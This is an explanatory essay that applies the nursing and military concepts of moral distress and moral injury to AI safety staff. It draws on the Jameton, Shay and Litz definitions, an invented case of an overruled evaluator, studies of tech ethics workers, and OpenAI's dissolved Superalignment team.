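# Moral Distress and Moral Injury in AI Safety Work

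## The two concepts and the work they are applied to

Moral distress and moral injury are terms for suffering that has a moral cause. Moral distress, a term from nursing ethics, is the distress of people whose institution keeps them from doing what they judge right. Moral injury, a term from psychiatric work with combat veterans, is lasting psychological and social harm after a serious moral violation or a betrayal by someone in legitimate authority. The sufferer may have committed the violation, failed to prevent it, witnessed it or only learned of it. The concept has since spread from the military to healthcare, police work, humanitarian aid and other fields, as Acampora, Munch-Jurisic and colleagues (2026) recount in *Moral injury research at a crossroads*.

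Moral injury has only recently been applied to work at technology companies. In *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession*, Skeadas, Louie and Roberts (2026) argue that it is a recurring condition among staff who deal with abuse and violence on online platforms. Their article is a commentary based on parallels with veterans. They call for research on these workers but present none. AI safety workers have a related job, but the parallel with soldiers is weaker for them because they work at desks, they can resign, and the gravest harms they try to prevent have not happened.

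### Safety staff and the decisions they do not make

Safety staff are the employees who study, test, report on or limit the dangers of an AI company's systems. Alignment researchers look for ways to make models behave as their developers intend, and study cases where the models do not. Evaluators test models before release to see, for instance, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Policy staff draft usage rules and safety commitments and deal with regulators. Abuse investigators look for customers who use the models for fraud, hacking or more serious abuse. Some of these employees can act directly, for example by closing an account, but safety staff mostly produce written work such as test results, safety reports and recommendations.

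They usually do not decide whether and when a model ships. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group may recommend release, further evaluation or stronger protections, but leadership makes the final decision in each case. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The group's members are senior people, yet they only advise, and ordinary evaluators, who supply the evidence for that advice, are further still from the decision.

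Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has added checks of a different kind. Its safety policy provides for Risk Reports, which set out the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. Some reports will rest partly on an argument about marginal risk, meaning the danger the company adds to what its competitors create anyway. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve those reports, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Since April 2026 the Trust can also request an outside review of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic. These checks let bodies above the executives oversee them, but they do not give a vote to the person who ran the tests.

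Executives also decide budgets, staffing and general company policy, as in most firms. Safety staff still influence all these decisions, because they write much of what the leadership reads beforehand, and a clear written warning is awkward to overrule. But they advise on decisions that other people make, and then often have to help carry them out. Nurses were in much the same position when the concept of moral distress arose in their profession.

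### Jameton: knowing what is right and being unable to do it

In the early 1980s the American ethicist Andrew Jameton discussed bioethics with nursing students, some of them already senior clinicians. In *What Moral Distress in Nursing History Could Suggest about the Future*, Jameton (2017) recalls that a few of them described with regret the painful procedures they had to perform on patients whom, in their experience, no treatment would save. A common example was suctioning the airways of people who had spent weeks on a respirator and were not going to leave the hospital alive. The standard textbooks of the time taught students to reason their way through hard cases, but these nurses thought they already knew the right answer and were under orders to act against it.

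Jameton coined the term "moral distress" in the 1984 textbook *Nursing Practice: The Ethical Issues*. Moral distress arises when a person is sure what ought to be done but "institutional constraints make it nearly impossible to pursue the right course of action" (quoted in Morley, 2018, *What is “moral distress” in nursing?*). The definition requires both a moral judgement and an obstacle outside the person who makes it.

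Jameton also had a political reason for using a separate term. According to *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* (VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues, 2025), he thought that talk of "dilemmas" located the problem in the nurse's deliberations and drew criticism away from the hospital and the colleagues who had obstructed the nurse. The word "distress" let a nurse say outright that something wrong had happened.

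*Understanding and Addressing Moral Distress*, by Epstein and Delgado, describes a case in which moral distress arises although nobody acts from malice or greed. An 82-year-old nursing home resident with dementia kicks and punches the people who care for him, and three of them have needed emergency treatment. His wife refuses sedation because she worries about side effects. The doctors, who would have to prescribe it, see him only briefly and do not grasp how bad things are. The nurses are certain that he needs some medication, but they cannot prescribe it. Their distress comes from their lack of power and from a failure to get the facts to those with the power to act.

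After an episode of moral distress ends, some of the distress tends to remain. Nursing researchers call this moral residue. Epstein and Delgado present a preliminary model in which the residue accumulates, so each new episode starts from a higher level than the last and reminds the nurse of earlier defeats.

Epstein and Delgado also accept internal constraints, such as self-doubt or fear of losing a job, which loosens Jameton's wording. Other authors go further and count distress from uncertainty or genuine dilemmas. Definitions can therefore be divided into narrow ones, which require a firm judgement and an external constraint, and broad ones, which do not.

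### Shay: betrayal by someone in authority

Jonathan Shay was for twenty years the psychiatrist of a small outpatient programme in Boston for combat veterans, many of whom had fought in Vietnam. In their accounts he heard a kind of wrong that also occurs at the start of Homer's *Iliad*, where the commander Agamemnon seizes the prize of honour of his best fighter, Achilles, in front of the whole army. In the resulting book, *Achilles in Vietnam* (1994), Shay observed that veterans usually recover from horror, fear and grief unless someone has also violated "what's right". *Defining Moral Injury*, a 2026 article, takes this passage as the first description of moral injury.

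Shay later defined the idea formally. The 2014 article *Moral Injury* names three conditions, all of which must be met: someone has betrayed "what's right", the betrayer has legitimate authority, and the stakes are high.

Shay uses "what's right" to translate the Greek *themis*, a moral order shared by a whole group, so a breach of one person's private scruples does not meet the definition. The authority condition excludes cruelty by an enemy or a stranger, and the high-stakes condition excludes everyday unfairness at work. Shay compares a military leader to a fiduciary, who has a duty to be attentive and careful and to put the interests of the people in their care before their own. This seems to imply that a leader who takes proper care but still makes a bad decision has not betrayed anyone.

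On this account, moral injury chiefly damages trust. The injured person comes to expect harm, exploitation and humiliation from others, and responds by striking first, withdrawing or deceiving. None of the three conditions mentions weapons, and Shay offers the military leader only as an example of legitimate authority. *A MacIntyrean account of chronic moral injury* applies the idea to bad management in ordinary workplaces.

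### Litz: what a person did, failed to stop or saw

Most researchers now use a definition from the psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues, who worked with veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan. *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* (Litz, Stein and colleagues, 2009) moved the focus from the commander to the service member. Their definition covers committing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about "acts that transgress deeply held moral beliefs and expectations". They call such experiences potentially morally injurious because many people go through them without lasting damage. Moral injury is the long-term harm that some people suffer afterwards.

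Shay gives an example that fits this second definition and involves no betrayal by a leader. A Marine sniper at Fallujah had an enemy sniper in his sights and saw that the man had a baby strapped to his chest. The Marine believed that the laws of war permitted the shot and that his duty to the Marines he was supporting required it. He fired and saw the round land.

Litz and colleagues also propose a mechanism, which begins when the act clashes with the person's beliefs about right and wrong and about their own decency. Someone who attributes the act to the pressures of one place and time can fit it into an otherwise intact life. If they instead attribute it to a permanent flaw in their character, they feel shame, which makes them withdraw from other people. This cuts them off from friends and comrades who might have offered a different view, and the longer it continues, the more certain they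 become that nobody could forgive them.

Litz and colleagues offered this as a working model. The studies behind it dealt mainly with killing and atrocities, and the authors wrote that researchers had yet to examine the separate effects of failing to prevent an atrocity or of learning about one. Office workers are more likely to experience moral injury in those two ways, so the part of the definition most relevant to safety staff had the least evidence behind it in 2009.

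It has still been very influential. *Ethical and epistemological considerations in applying moral injury (MI) concepts* reports that 96 of the 124 studies in a review cited it. Acampora and colleagues see both good and bad in this success. They think it turned a broken relationship between leaders and subordinates into a conflict within one person, so the organisation was no longer considered. However, both definitions can apply to the same event. Shay describes a Marine who obeys an order to leave a wounded friend behind. Obeying is the Marine's own act, even though the order may also be a betrayal.

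Since the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers have also merged moral injury with moral distress. VanderWeele and colleagues, for example, define moral injury as moral distress that persists. Merging the two helps clinicians, because the length and severity of the suffering determine what care someone needs. It is less useful for judging a workplace, because a scale of severity leaves out who did what to whom, which is where the original definitions differ most.

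### Burnout, PTSD, dilemmas and disagreement

Burnout is exhaustion, detachment from work and a reduced sense of effectiveness caused by chronic work stress. It doesn't require a moral judgement, but Epstein and Delgado list it as a possible consequence of repeated moral distress, so one person may well have both.

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) arises from threat and fear. In Shay's description, the habits that kept a person alive in danger persist after the danger has gone. Moral injury centres on shame, guilt or betrayal and can occur where nobody was in danger, though the same event can cause both conditions.

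In a moral dilemma, two or more courses of action are defensible and each has a serious drawback. Epstein and Delgado give the example of a 92-year-old man with advanced Alzheimer's disease. His children want him to have a feeding tube, while his carers want to keep him comfortable without one.

Plain disagreement with an employer is more common than any of these. In such cases, an employee thinks a decision is unwise but accepts that the manager had the right to make it and does not believe it wrongs anyone. Many arguments about launch dates are presumably like this.

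Neither moral distress nor moral injury is a psychiatric diagnosis, and Litz and colleagues said they were not arguing for a new one. Harvard IQSS's *DSM recognizes moral injury, thanks to Human Flourishing Program research* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the American Psychiatric Association widened a category in its diagnostic manual from "Religious or Spiritual Problem" to "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem". The category is for problems that may deserve a clinician's attention but are not mental disorders. Even this label requires someone to examine the person. A resignation letter or an interview is evidence of what an employee thought of the company, but readers cannot use it to diagnose the employee.

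### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at an AI company has to test a new model for dangerous capabilities and judges that the work needs six weeks, but management allows only one. The evaluator objects in writing, the leadership overrules the objection, and the company releases the model on schedule. The published safety report carries the evaluator's name.

Under Jameton's definition, the wrong is the constraint placed on the evaluator, whether or not the model later harms anyone. The evaluator judged that the model should not be released without proper testing, and the company made that testing impossible. It matters, however, whether the evaluator's judgement is moral or only technical. "Six weeks" is by itself a technical estimate, about which competent colleagues might differ. It becomes a moral judgement only if the evaluator also believes that releasing the model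 after one week exposes people to a risk the company has no right to impose on them.

Shay's definition concerns what the leaders did. They hold legitimate authority, and the stakes are high if the dangers under test are real. Whether they betrayed what was right depends on facts that the case leaves open. The evaluator has a good claim that they did if the company had promised its staff or the public a certain standard of testing and then dropped it to meet a launch date. The claim is weak, however upset the evaluator may be, if the leaders listened, weighed the objection and honestly concluded that one week was enough.

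Under the definition given by Litz and colleagues, the evaluator's own conduct may count as a transgression. The evaluator failed to prevent the release and, perhaps worse, signed a report that readers will take as assurance. The definition also includes learning about a transgression, so if this was one, it covers a colleague from another team who hears about it later. Litz and colleagues add that the act must severely and abruptly contradict the person's moral expectations. Signing an accurate report that openly states how long the testing lasted would hardly do so, though signing a misleading one might.

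There are three views of what safety staff in such positions suffer from. The first is that moral distress fits, because they form moral judgements about risk and lack the power to act on them. The second is that moral injury fits, because leaders have broken commitments that staff relied on, or because staff have taken part in something they believe to be wrong. The third is that ordinary work strain (long hours, insecure jobs, fear about the future) explains most of the suffering. The disagreement is over four questions: whether people who are uncertain and free to resign can have either condition, how close a person must be to actual harm, whether existing questionnaires can measure either condition in this group, and whether the remedy is to treat the person or to change the institution.

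## The case that moral distress fits: safety staff without the power to decide

AI companies hire safety staff to judge how dangerous a system is, then leave the decision about that system to other people. On the view that moral distress fits, this arrangement is enough to produce what Jameton saw in nurses. It requires only an employee who has concluded that a release is wrong and has no way to stop it. No model has to have hurt anyone, and no executive has to have lied or broken a promise. The view has an advantage in a field where the gravest harms are still predictions, because both conditions can hold on the day of the release, years before anyone knows whether the danger was real.

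### Judgement, constraint and distress

On Jameton's account, moral distress follows when institutional constraints stop someone from acting on a moral judgement. Midtbust, Gjengedal and Alnes (2022), in *Moral distress*, interviewed 20 nursing staff in four Norwegian care homes, and their interviews help explain why people low in a hierarchy may reach a firmer judgement than those above them. Some relatives of residents dying with severe dementia demanded intravenous treatment for every infection. On their occasional visits they might find a parent who seemed comfortable, while the staff saw the pain and difficulty eating between visits. An evaluator can be in a similar position after spending days coaxing dangerous instructions out of a model. The evaluator has watched it fail many times, while the leadership may see only a line in a summary.

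A person close to the evidence can still be wrong. In UK HealthCare's *Interview Transcript*, the nursing scholar Ann Hamric says intensive care doctors think of the one patient in a hundred who could still walk out of the unit, while nurses think of the other 99, who will suffer for nothing. She considers both groups right. An executive who releases a model early may also have legitimate reasons, such as the benefits to users or the risk that a less careful competitor releases one first. Jameton's definition describes a person who has reached a judgement and cannot act on it. It does not settle whether the judgement is right, and a person can suffer just as much over a mistaken one.

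The constraint on safety staff is often that they have responsibility without authority. An evaluator signs the report and must answer to colleagues for anything the tests missed, but cannot delay the launch. Other people also set the deadlines, and an evaluator given one week cannot do six weeks of testing. Leaders can overrule the evaluator's advice without refuting it. Nurses face similar constraints. Epstein and Delgado list inadequate staffing and false hope given to patients among the common sources of moral distress, and cost pressure, fear of legal action and imbalances of power among the external constraints. A safety report that sounds more reassuring than the test results would give false hope in a similar way.

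Staff can also be constrained in what they may tell others. Hamric recalls a college student who had a minor skin graft, stopped breathing properly in an understaffed recovery room and never regained consciousness. The doctors argued over who was at fault, the hospital's risk manager advised everyone to say little, and nobody gave the family a straight answer. Eventually a nurse laid the patient's chart on his bed, told his mother to read it, and resigned. Hamric does not think the risk manager meant any harm, since he was protecting the hospital from liability as he understood it. Safety staff who have signed confidentiality agreements could face the same conflict if they knew of a serious incident their company had not disclosed.

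In the UK Moral Distress Education Project's *Elizabeth Epstein, Ph.D., RN, Interview Transcript* (2022), Epstein lists anxiety, frustration and a sense of taking part in something wrong as short-term effects of moral distress. Epstein separates this from ordinary sadness. A nurse who gives a dying patient dignity and peace may grieve, but can go home knowing that the care was right. Moral distress in safety staff is just as easy to confuse with fear that AI will end in disaster. That fear is emotional distress, and people with no connection to the industry have it too. Moral distress concerns the employee's own part in what the company does.

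The same situation doesn't affect everyone alike. Epstein and Delgado stress that some nurses on a ward may be untroubled by a case that torments their colleagues, and that the untroubled nurses are no less moral. An impossible testing deadline is therefore a reason to look for moral distress in a safety team, but it doesn't prove that any particular member has it.

### From one episode to the next

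In 1993 Jameton divided moral distress into two kinds. Initial distress is the frustration, anger and anxiety that people feel when they face an institutional obstacle or a conflict over values. Reactive distress is what they feel when they "do not act upon their initial distress" (quoted in Midtbust et al.). An evaluator would feel initial distress when management refused the extra five weeks, and reactive distress after saying nothing and signing the report.

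Later writers generally treat reactive distress and moral residue as the same thing, but their definitions differ. Jameton ties reactive distress to a failure to act, so it might seem not to apply to an evaluator who protested in writing. Epstein and Delgado take their description of moral residue from Webster and Bayliss, who include having "allowed ourselves to be compromised". That covers an evaluator who protested, was overruled, and then helped with the launch. This description suits safety work better, because objecting to a release and working on it are often parts of the same job.

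The idea that residue accumulates came from interviews on a different question. For a doctoral dissertation, Epstein asked nurses and doctors what it was like to care for one particular baby, who had died after a decision to withdraw treatment, but they kept talking about other babies. Hamric, who worked on the material with Epstein, remembers that they both wondered why.

*Moral Distress, Moral Residue, and the Crescendo Effect* (Epstein and Hamric, 2009) models the crescendo effect with two lines. The first shows distress within a single episode, which climbs while the situation continues and drops when the patient dies or leaves, though not to zero. The second shows the moral residue, which rises gradually from one episode to the next. Problems on a ward tend to repeat, so a new case can remind staff of earlier ones early on. Hamric has heard nurses say "here we go again" about a patient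 who had only just arrived and whose case they did not yet know.

The model has three possible end points: people may become numb and stop noticing moral problems, object more forcefully, or burn out. Hamric considers the numbness very dangerous because nurses then protect themselves by avoiding the patients who upset them.

### The evaluator through three releases

Suppose the evaluator from the invented case works on three releases in eighteen months, and each time management allows one week for tests that need six.

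Before the first release, the evaluator is calm and assumes that a good argument will win more time. Distress rises during the week, peaks when leadership overrules the objection, and falls after the launch, when there is nothing left to decide. No incident follows, but the evaluator remembers that nobody answered the argument.

The second model is more capable than the first. The evaluator now expects a refusal before asking, so the distress begins at the planning meeting. Although the schedule is the same, the distress peaks higher, and after the launch it settles at a higher level than it did after the first release.

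By the third release, the email announcing the schedule is enough to trigger the distress. The evaluator may go numb, fill in the report from a template and stop asking for six weeks. The evaluator may instead object more forcefully, for instance by refusing to sign, or burn out and look for another job. If the evaluator goes numb, management could easily mistake the silence for agreement and lose a warning without noticing.

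The parallel with a hospital is weaker in one respect, because a nurse usually learns what happened to the patient, whereas an evaluator learns little from a launch without incidents. The model may have been safe, or the danger may not have appeared yet. The evaluator might take the lack of incidents as a sign that one week was enough, in which case the residue should shrink. Or the episode might never fully end, because customers keep using the model. Epstein and Hamric based their model of moral distress on cases that ended in death or discharge, so it doesn't show which of these to expect.

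Having a little control might also slow the rise in distress. Epstein describes a hospital team who had to continue painful treatment of a dying child because the parents were not ready to stop it. The staff could not change that decision, but they agreed on a plan to treat his pain better and cut back on invasive procedures, and Epstein thinks they felt a lot better afterwards. This suggests that powerlessness causes much of the harm. An evaluator who loses the argument over the schedule but gets a plain statement of the testing time into the published report might likewise carry less distress into the next release.

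### Tests of the crescendo effect

Three years after the model appeared, Hamric (2012) wrote in *Empirical Research on Moral Distress* that it had "yet to be directly tested". Testing it was difficult partly because researchers had no separate scale for residue, and Hamric's own revised questionnaire captured distress and residue together. A direct test would require following the same people through several episodes and checking whether their distress between episodes rises.

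Most of the support since then is indirect. In *The relationship between futile care perception and moral distress*, nurses with more than four years of intensive care experience reported more moral distress than their less experienced colleagues. Epstein and Delgado cite two studies with a similar pattern and one without it. But years of experience are a poor measure of repeated episodes. Senior nurses may report more distress because they get harder cases, which would look like a crescendo. A real crescendo could also be missed if the nurses who suffered most had already left.

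*Moral distress and turnover intention in deceased donor organ procurement teams*, a study of Serbian transplant staff, found that those with more moral distress were more likely to want to leave (a correlation of 0.52). It describes its results as consistent with the crescendo effect, but a survey taken at a single time cannot show that distress has risen. Moral causes are also hard to separate from others in such data. Oelhafen, Monteverde and Trachsel (2024) argue in *Overestimating prevalence* that research on moral distress often overlooks the many other features of a job that upset people and make them leave.

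Repeated measurements are more informative than single ones. *Physicians' Distress Related to Moral Issues and Mental Health* reports on 108 doctors who were assessed twice between two late waves of COVID-19. Three months after the first of these waves, the doctors' moral distress had fallen, but their moral injury persisted. The model predicts such a fall at the end of an episode, but two measurements cannot show whether moral distress would have started at a higher level in the next wave.

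Repetition could also reduce distress. *Moral distress in healthcare professionals working with motor neuron disease* raises the possibility that some people learn to cope and reason better through repeated exposure, which the nursing literature calls moral resilience. Two-thirds of the respondents in that survey recognised moral distress in their work, but its intensity was generally low. If resilience is the more common response, the evaluator would find the third release easier than the first. The crescendo effect is still only a plausible hypothesis, based on interviews with clinicians.

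### Technology workers whose advice others can ignore

Apart from surveys of AI safety workers, which bear more on ordinary work strain, the closest evidence comes from studies of software engineers and AI ethics staff. None of these studies was about catastrophic risk or focused on the companies that build the most advanced models. The largest study surveyed engineers who worked on many kinds of software, and the others looked at work on AI ethics, fairness or bias. Because the studies used interviews, open questions and observation, they can show whether judgement, constraint and distress ever occur together in desk jobs, but not how common moral distress is.

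In 2022, Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns over software they had worked on, and interviewed 21 of them (*It's about power*, 2023). The respondents had been writing code for 17 years on average. Their most frequent concerns were about military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance.

One interviewee's story contains every part of Jameton's account. His client wanted software that rounded the coordinates of houses when checking whether they qualified for insurance, and he saw that the rounding would wrongly deny some people cover. He had once lost belongings in a flood. He proposed that the software answer "maybe" for houses near a boundary, so that someone would check. The client told him she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. He told the researchers that the experience left him anxious, depressed and cynical, and that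 he avoided getting too involved in later jobs so that they would be easier to leave. This sounds much like moral residue, though it is one man's recollection and nobody assessed him.

Engineers' power to change things depended heavily on how much of the business they were questioning. One company eagerly investigated an error in its safety simulations for construction cranes. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in objecting to the lending, because the only remedy was to close the firm. Safety staff probably face a similar range. A modest request, such as two more weeks of testing, may well succeed, but an employee who thinks that nobody should build the next model is asking the company to abandon its main purpose.

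Some engineers also had more power than the moral distress view suggests. One who worked on hospital software refused to take part in a rushed update and dared his manager to fire him, and management reconsidered. Widder and colleagues point out that people with ethical concerns chose to join the study, so its results do not show how common any concern is in general.

Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied people whose jobs were closer to those of safety staff, because raising problems was what their employers had hired them to do. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. They found three main barriers:

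- **Product launches came first.** Ethics staff often saw a product only near the end of its development, when any serious change would delay it. "We don't have time for this," product teams would tell one of them, usually without hostility.
- **Companies rewarded what they could count.** An intern at a firm that lived on user engagement had to look for proof that a harmful feature would cost more money than restricting it. He did not see any evidence that strong during his time there.
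- **Frequent reorganisations broke up working relationships.** Ethics staff relied on persuasion because they had no authority to require changes, so they lost much of their influence when their contacts moved. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

Measurement may be less of a barrier for safety staff in some ways, because tests for dangerous capabilities produce scores. But it may be harder to compare a launch's risks with its revenue, because a catastrophe that has not happened leaves no record of losses.

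Without formal authority, ethics workers had to speak up as individuals and bear the consequences for their careers. Ali and colleagues conclude that companies in effect shift the risk onto these employees, especially those from marginalised backgrounds. A man they call Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to be the one who discovered a problem just before a launch, and he had no protection if he reported it. He said people in that position are "often not senior enough to be making those decisions".

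Dave's account clearly describes responsibility without authority. But he left before the crisis he feared had come, so he was describing dread of a future constraint, while Jameton's definition concerns a constraint that a person has actually met. The sample may also be unrepresentative. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Those refusals may have excluded the worst cases, or people with grievances may have been more willing to talk. The lack of authority is probably not unique to this group, since *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) also describes the mandate and decision-making power of AI ethics teams as precarious.

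A supportive employer does not necessarily prevent the problem. In *Why do we do this?*, Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues (2025) studied a European city government that had published principles for the responsible use of data and trained its technical teams to apply them. From autumn 2023, one researcher spent five weeks on site with two teams and attended meetings online over three months. The researchers held 13 interviews and sat in on 30 team meetings. Their paper follows one team with five core members, who willingly used the city's ethics toolkit and kept asking what they were doing wrong.

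Using the toolkit, the team learned to notice problems that they had no power to solve. For example, they had built a model to measure the width of pavements for wheelchair users, then realised that officials could use it to fine people for badly parked bicycles and misplaced flowerpots. They felt responsible for raising such risks, but managers or politicians had the final say. "Nadine", whose job was to turn the team's ethical discussions into tasks, said that her title, which the researchers replaced with "Ethics Owner", put "too much on my shoulder". Her colleagues eased some of the strain by reviewing each other's work and talking problems over, but the wider organisation offered no comparable help.

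Rattay and colleagues call the team's experience moral stress, a term from management research for the anxiety people feel when they are unsure whether they can meet their moral obligations. They treat it as another name for moral distress, but the two differ under a narrow definition, because Jameton's nurses knew what they should do and the city's team often did not. The study therefore supports the moral distress view only if the definition is broad enough to include uncertainty. It is also a close study of just five people, and the researchers themselves identified the stress from what they saw and heard.

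Malone-Gawu's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), reports similar pressures on people who build and oversee AI systems. In interviews about bias, nine practitioners described having to justify fairness work in organisations that ran on deadlines, budgets and performance metrics. They also described good intentions that weakened as projects went on, which Malone-Gawu attributes to ambiguous policies and rapid development cycles. This is evidence of constraint more than of distress, and nine people's accounts cannot establish whether any distress grew from one project to the next, as the crescendo effect would predict.

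Distress of this kind could be stronger or weaker among people who work on catastrophic risk. Safety staff usually cannot point to someone whom a system has already treated badly, as fairness staff often can. They may therefore be less certain that a release is wrong, and fewer of them would then meet the narrow definition. But they believe that far more is at stake, which could make it harder to accept being overruled.

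## The case that moral injury fits: broken commitments and betrayal by leaders

Some safety staff work for companies that made promises about safety, unlike a nurse who cannot prescribe a sedative and was never told she could. AI companies have publicly committed computing power to safety research and pledged to stop training if their safeguards were not ready. Such commitments give people a reason to choose one employer over another. On the view that moral injury fits, the serious harm comes when leaders drop a commitment after staff have relied on it.

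The case for moral injury is most persuasive when it combines the two definitions. Suppose a respected researcher joins a company because of its safety pledge, and the researcher's presence makes the pledge more believable to customers, regulators and future recruits. If the company's leaders later break the pledge, they have betrayed the researcher, as in Shay's definition. The researcher has also helped the company win trust it did not deserve, which might count as a transgression under Litz and colleagues' definition. Resigning would not undo that help. The concept of moral distress covers the frustration of being overruled, but it describes less well the broken trust and guilt over past work, both of which could outlast the job.

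### From a wrong act to lasting shame

In full, the mechanism that Litz and colleagues propose would run like this for an evaluator who has signed a misleading safety report:

1. The act clashes with the person's moral beliefs. The evaluator thinks a safety report should be an honest warning, and has just signed one that hides how little testing took place.
2. The person looks for an explanation. It matters whether the cause seems lasting or temporary, whether it seems to affect the person's whole life or only this situation, and whether it lies in the person or in the circumstances. "We only had a week" is temporary, limited and external. "I am a coward" is lasting, general and the evaluator's own fault.
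3. The explanation shapes the emotion. Guilt concerns the act, and often moves people to confess or make amends. Shame concerns the whole person, and moves them to hide.
4. The ashamed person withdraws. The evaluator stops having lunch with the team and avoids friends who ask about work.
5. Alone, the evaluator hears nobody else's view of what happened and finds no reason for self-forgiveness.
6. Self-condemnation sets in, along with unwanted memories, avoidance and numbness. Some people also sabotage their own prospects or lose hope. All this drives others further away, which makes forgiveness less likely still.

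The model explains how two evaluators could sign the same report and only one of them suffer for years. Under the same model, a colleague might interrupt the process at the fifth step by saying "I signed it too." Confidentiality rules might make that conversation harder, at least with anyone outside the company.

The second step makes the model hard to apply to safety staff. Because they lack power, they can truthfully give an external explanation, that management set the deadline and made the decision. They should therefore find it easier than the Marine sniper did to avoid blaming themselves. If the model is right, the people most at risk are senior staff who had a real say, or anyone who could have objected but kept quiet for the sake of a promotion. The moral distress view predicts nearly the opposite, that the least powerful staff should suffer most.

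### Betrayal by leaders and institutions

In Shay's account, a leader commits the wrong. An evaluator who discovers that management secretly removed a warning from a report has nothing to be ashamed of. The likely reactions are anger and a loss of trust, first in those managers and then perhaps in anything the company says about safety. At worst, the evaluator treats every assurance at the next job as a lie too.

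Shay's definition requires a person in authority who commits the betrayal, but a commitment can also lapse without anyone deciding to break it. Managers may give each new product priority until no resources are left for the safety team. The term "institutional betrayal", from the psychologists Carly Smith and Jennifer Freyd, fits such cases better. It refers to harm that an institution does to people who depend on it, including by failing to act. The idea grew out of Freyd's earlier argument that abuse does more damage when the victim relies on the abuser.

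In 2013 Smith and Freyd published a survey that asked 345 women at a university about unwanted sexual experiences and the institution's part in them, for example whether it had made them difficult to report. Among women with such experiences, those who also reported institutional betrayal had more anxiety and dissociation, a sense of being cut off from oneself or one's surroundings.

Safety staff depend on their employers for access to models and computing power as well as a salary. Researchers can study the most advanced models from the inside at only a few companies, and they may need more computing power than a university can provide. A researcher could therefore lose years of work if an employer breaks a promise. But the women in the survey had already suffered one harm, and the institution's conduct was associated with worse symptoms. The study cannot show that a broken institutional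 promise causes lasting harm to someone who has suffered nothing else.

### The argument from trust and safety work

Skeadas and colleagues come closest to making this case for technology workers. They write that many people who choose trust and safety work want to protect others, and that some are veterans or former members of military intelligence. Like soldiers, these employees report burnout and grief over their jobs. Skeadas and colleagues see those symptoms as signs of a deeper injury to the employees' sense of who they are.

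They then describe how the work could cause that injury. A company may praise or promote someone for work that the person privately thinks is bad for humanity, leaving them both proud and ashamed. A team may see a harm it could reduce and decide to give it low priority, and anyone who challenges that decision risks being seen as disloyal. After layoffs, those who leave may realise that the protections they built will weaken because nobody is left to argue for them.

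The last of these has a close parallel in AI safety. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded its seven-person mission alignment team, whose job was to keep the company's work true to its founding purpose. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was "wrapping up". If so, closing the team was routine. But a member who thought the work was unfinished could see the closure the way Skeadas and colleagues see layoffs.

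The weakest part of Skeadas and colleagues' argument is the inference from shared symptoms, because burnout, depression and grief have many causes. An exhausted moderator and an exhausted soldier might both have moral injury, or the moderator might be overworked and underpaid. To tell which, researchers would have to ask what happened to each person and what they feel guilty or angry about. Skeadas and colleagues, who write as practitioners, leave that work to future research.

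They also stretch the concept a long way. One of their examples of betrayal is the US government's refusal of skilled-worker visas to people it accuses of censorship. Hostile treatment by a government differs from a broken promise by one's own leaders, even though the government has authority over visa applicants. If the concept covers both, it is hard to say which serious grievances at work it would exclude.

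Their account of a team that chooses to ignore a preventable harm is stronger because it specifies a wrong and the employee's part in it. It applies more directly to trust and safety staff than to evaluators, and most directly to the content moderators who view the material. Moderators and their colleagues can often see whom a decision has hurt, whereas evaluators mostly judge harms that may never occur.

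### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, led it. The company publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to the team, as Lawfare recounts, and dissolved it almost as soon as both leaders left in May 2024. Leike wrote afterwards that the team had been "struggling for compute." Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point."

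Two of Shay's three conditions are easy to establish. OpenAI's executives had legitimate authority over its computing power. The stakes were high by the company's own account, because it had set up the team to prevent human extinction. OpenAI could hardly defend itself by arguing that such fears were overblown, as some prominent researchers such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng thought, because it had created the team on the opposite assumption.

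Whether the leaders betrayed "what's right" depends on what they had promised. OpenAI promised less than many later accounts suggest. It offered a fifth of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement, to be used over four years. That amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips, and Leike left before the first year was over. But Tech Brew, citing a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that the team's actual share was around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware. At that rate, it is hard to see how the team would have reached the promised amount.

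The team also had good reason to rely on the pledge. Computing power determines which experiments alignment researchers can run, so a team plans its research around the supply it expects. A public promise also sets a standard that everyone involved can recognise, which matters because Shay's definition excludes breaches of one person's private scruples.

OpenAI could have had a good reason to move computing power elsewhere. After Leike left, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, responded that the company was willing to delay releases that did not meet its safety bar. Altman later told the *New Yorker* that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety, and that OpenAI would still run safety projects. Neither statement explains why the team received so little computing power. On the public evidence, this is the clearest case of a company breaking a specific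 promise to its safety staff.

However, Leike's posts describe a long disagreement and a struggle for resources, but not shame or an inability to trust anyone again. Within weeks he had moved to Anthropic to continue similar research. An episode can meet all three of Shay's conditions without injuring everyone involved, just as many people go through potentially morally injurious events unharmed.

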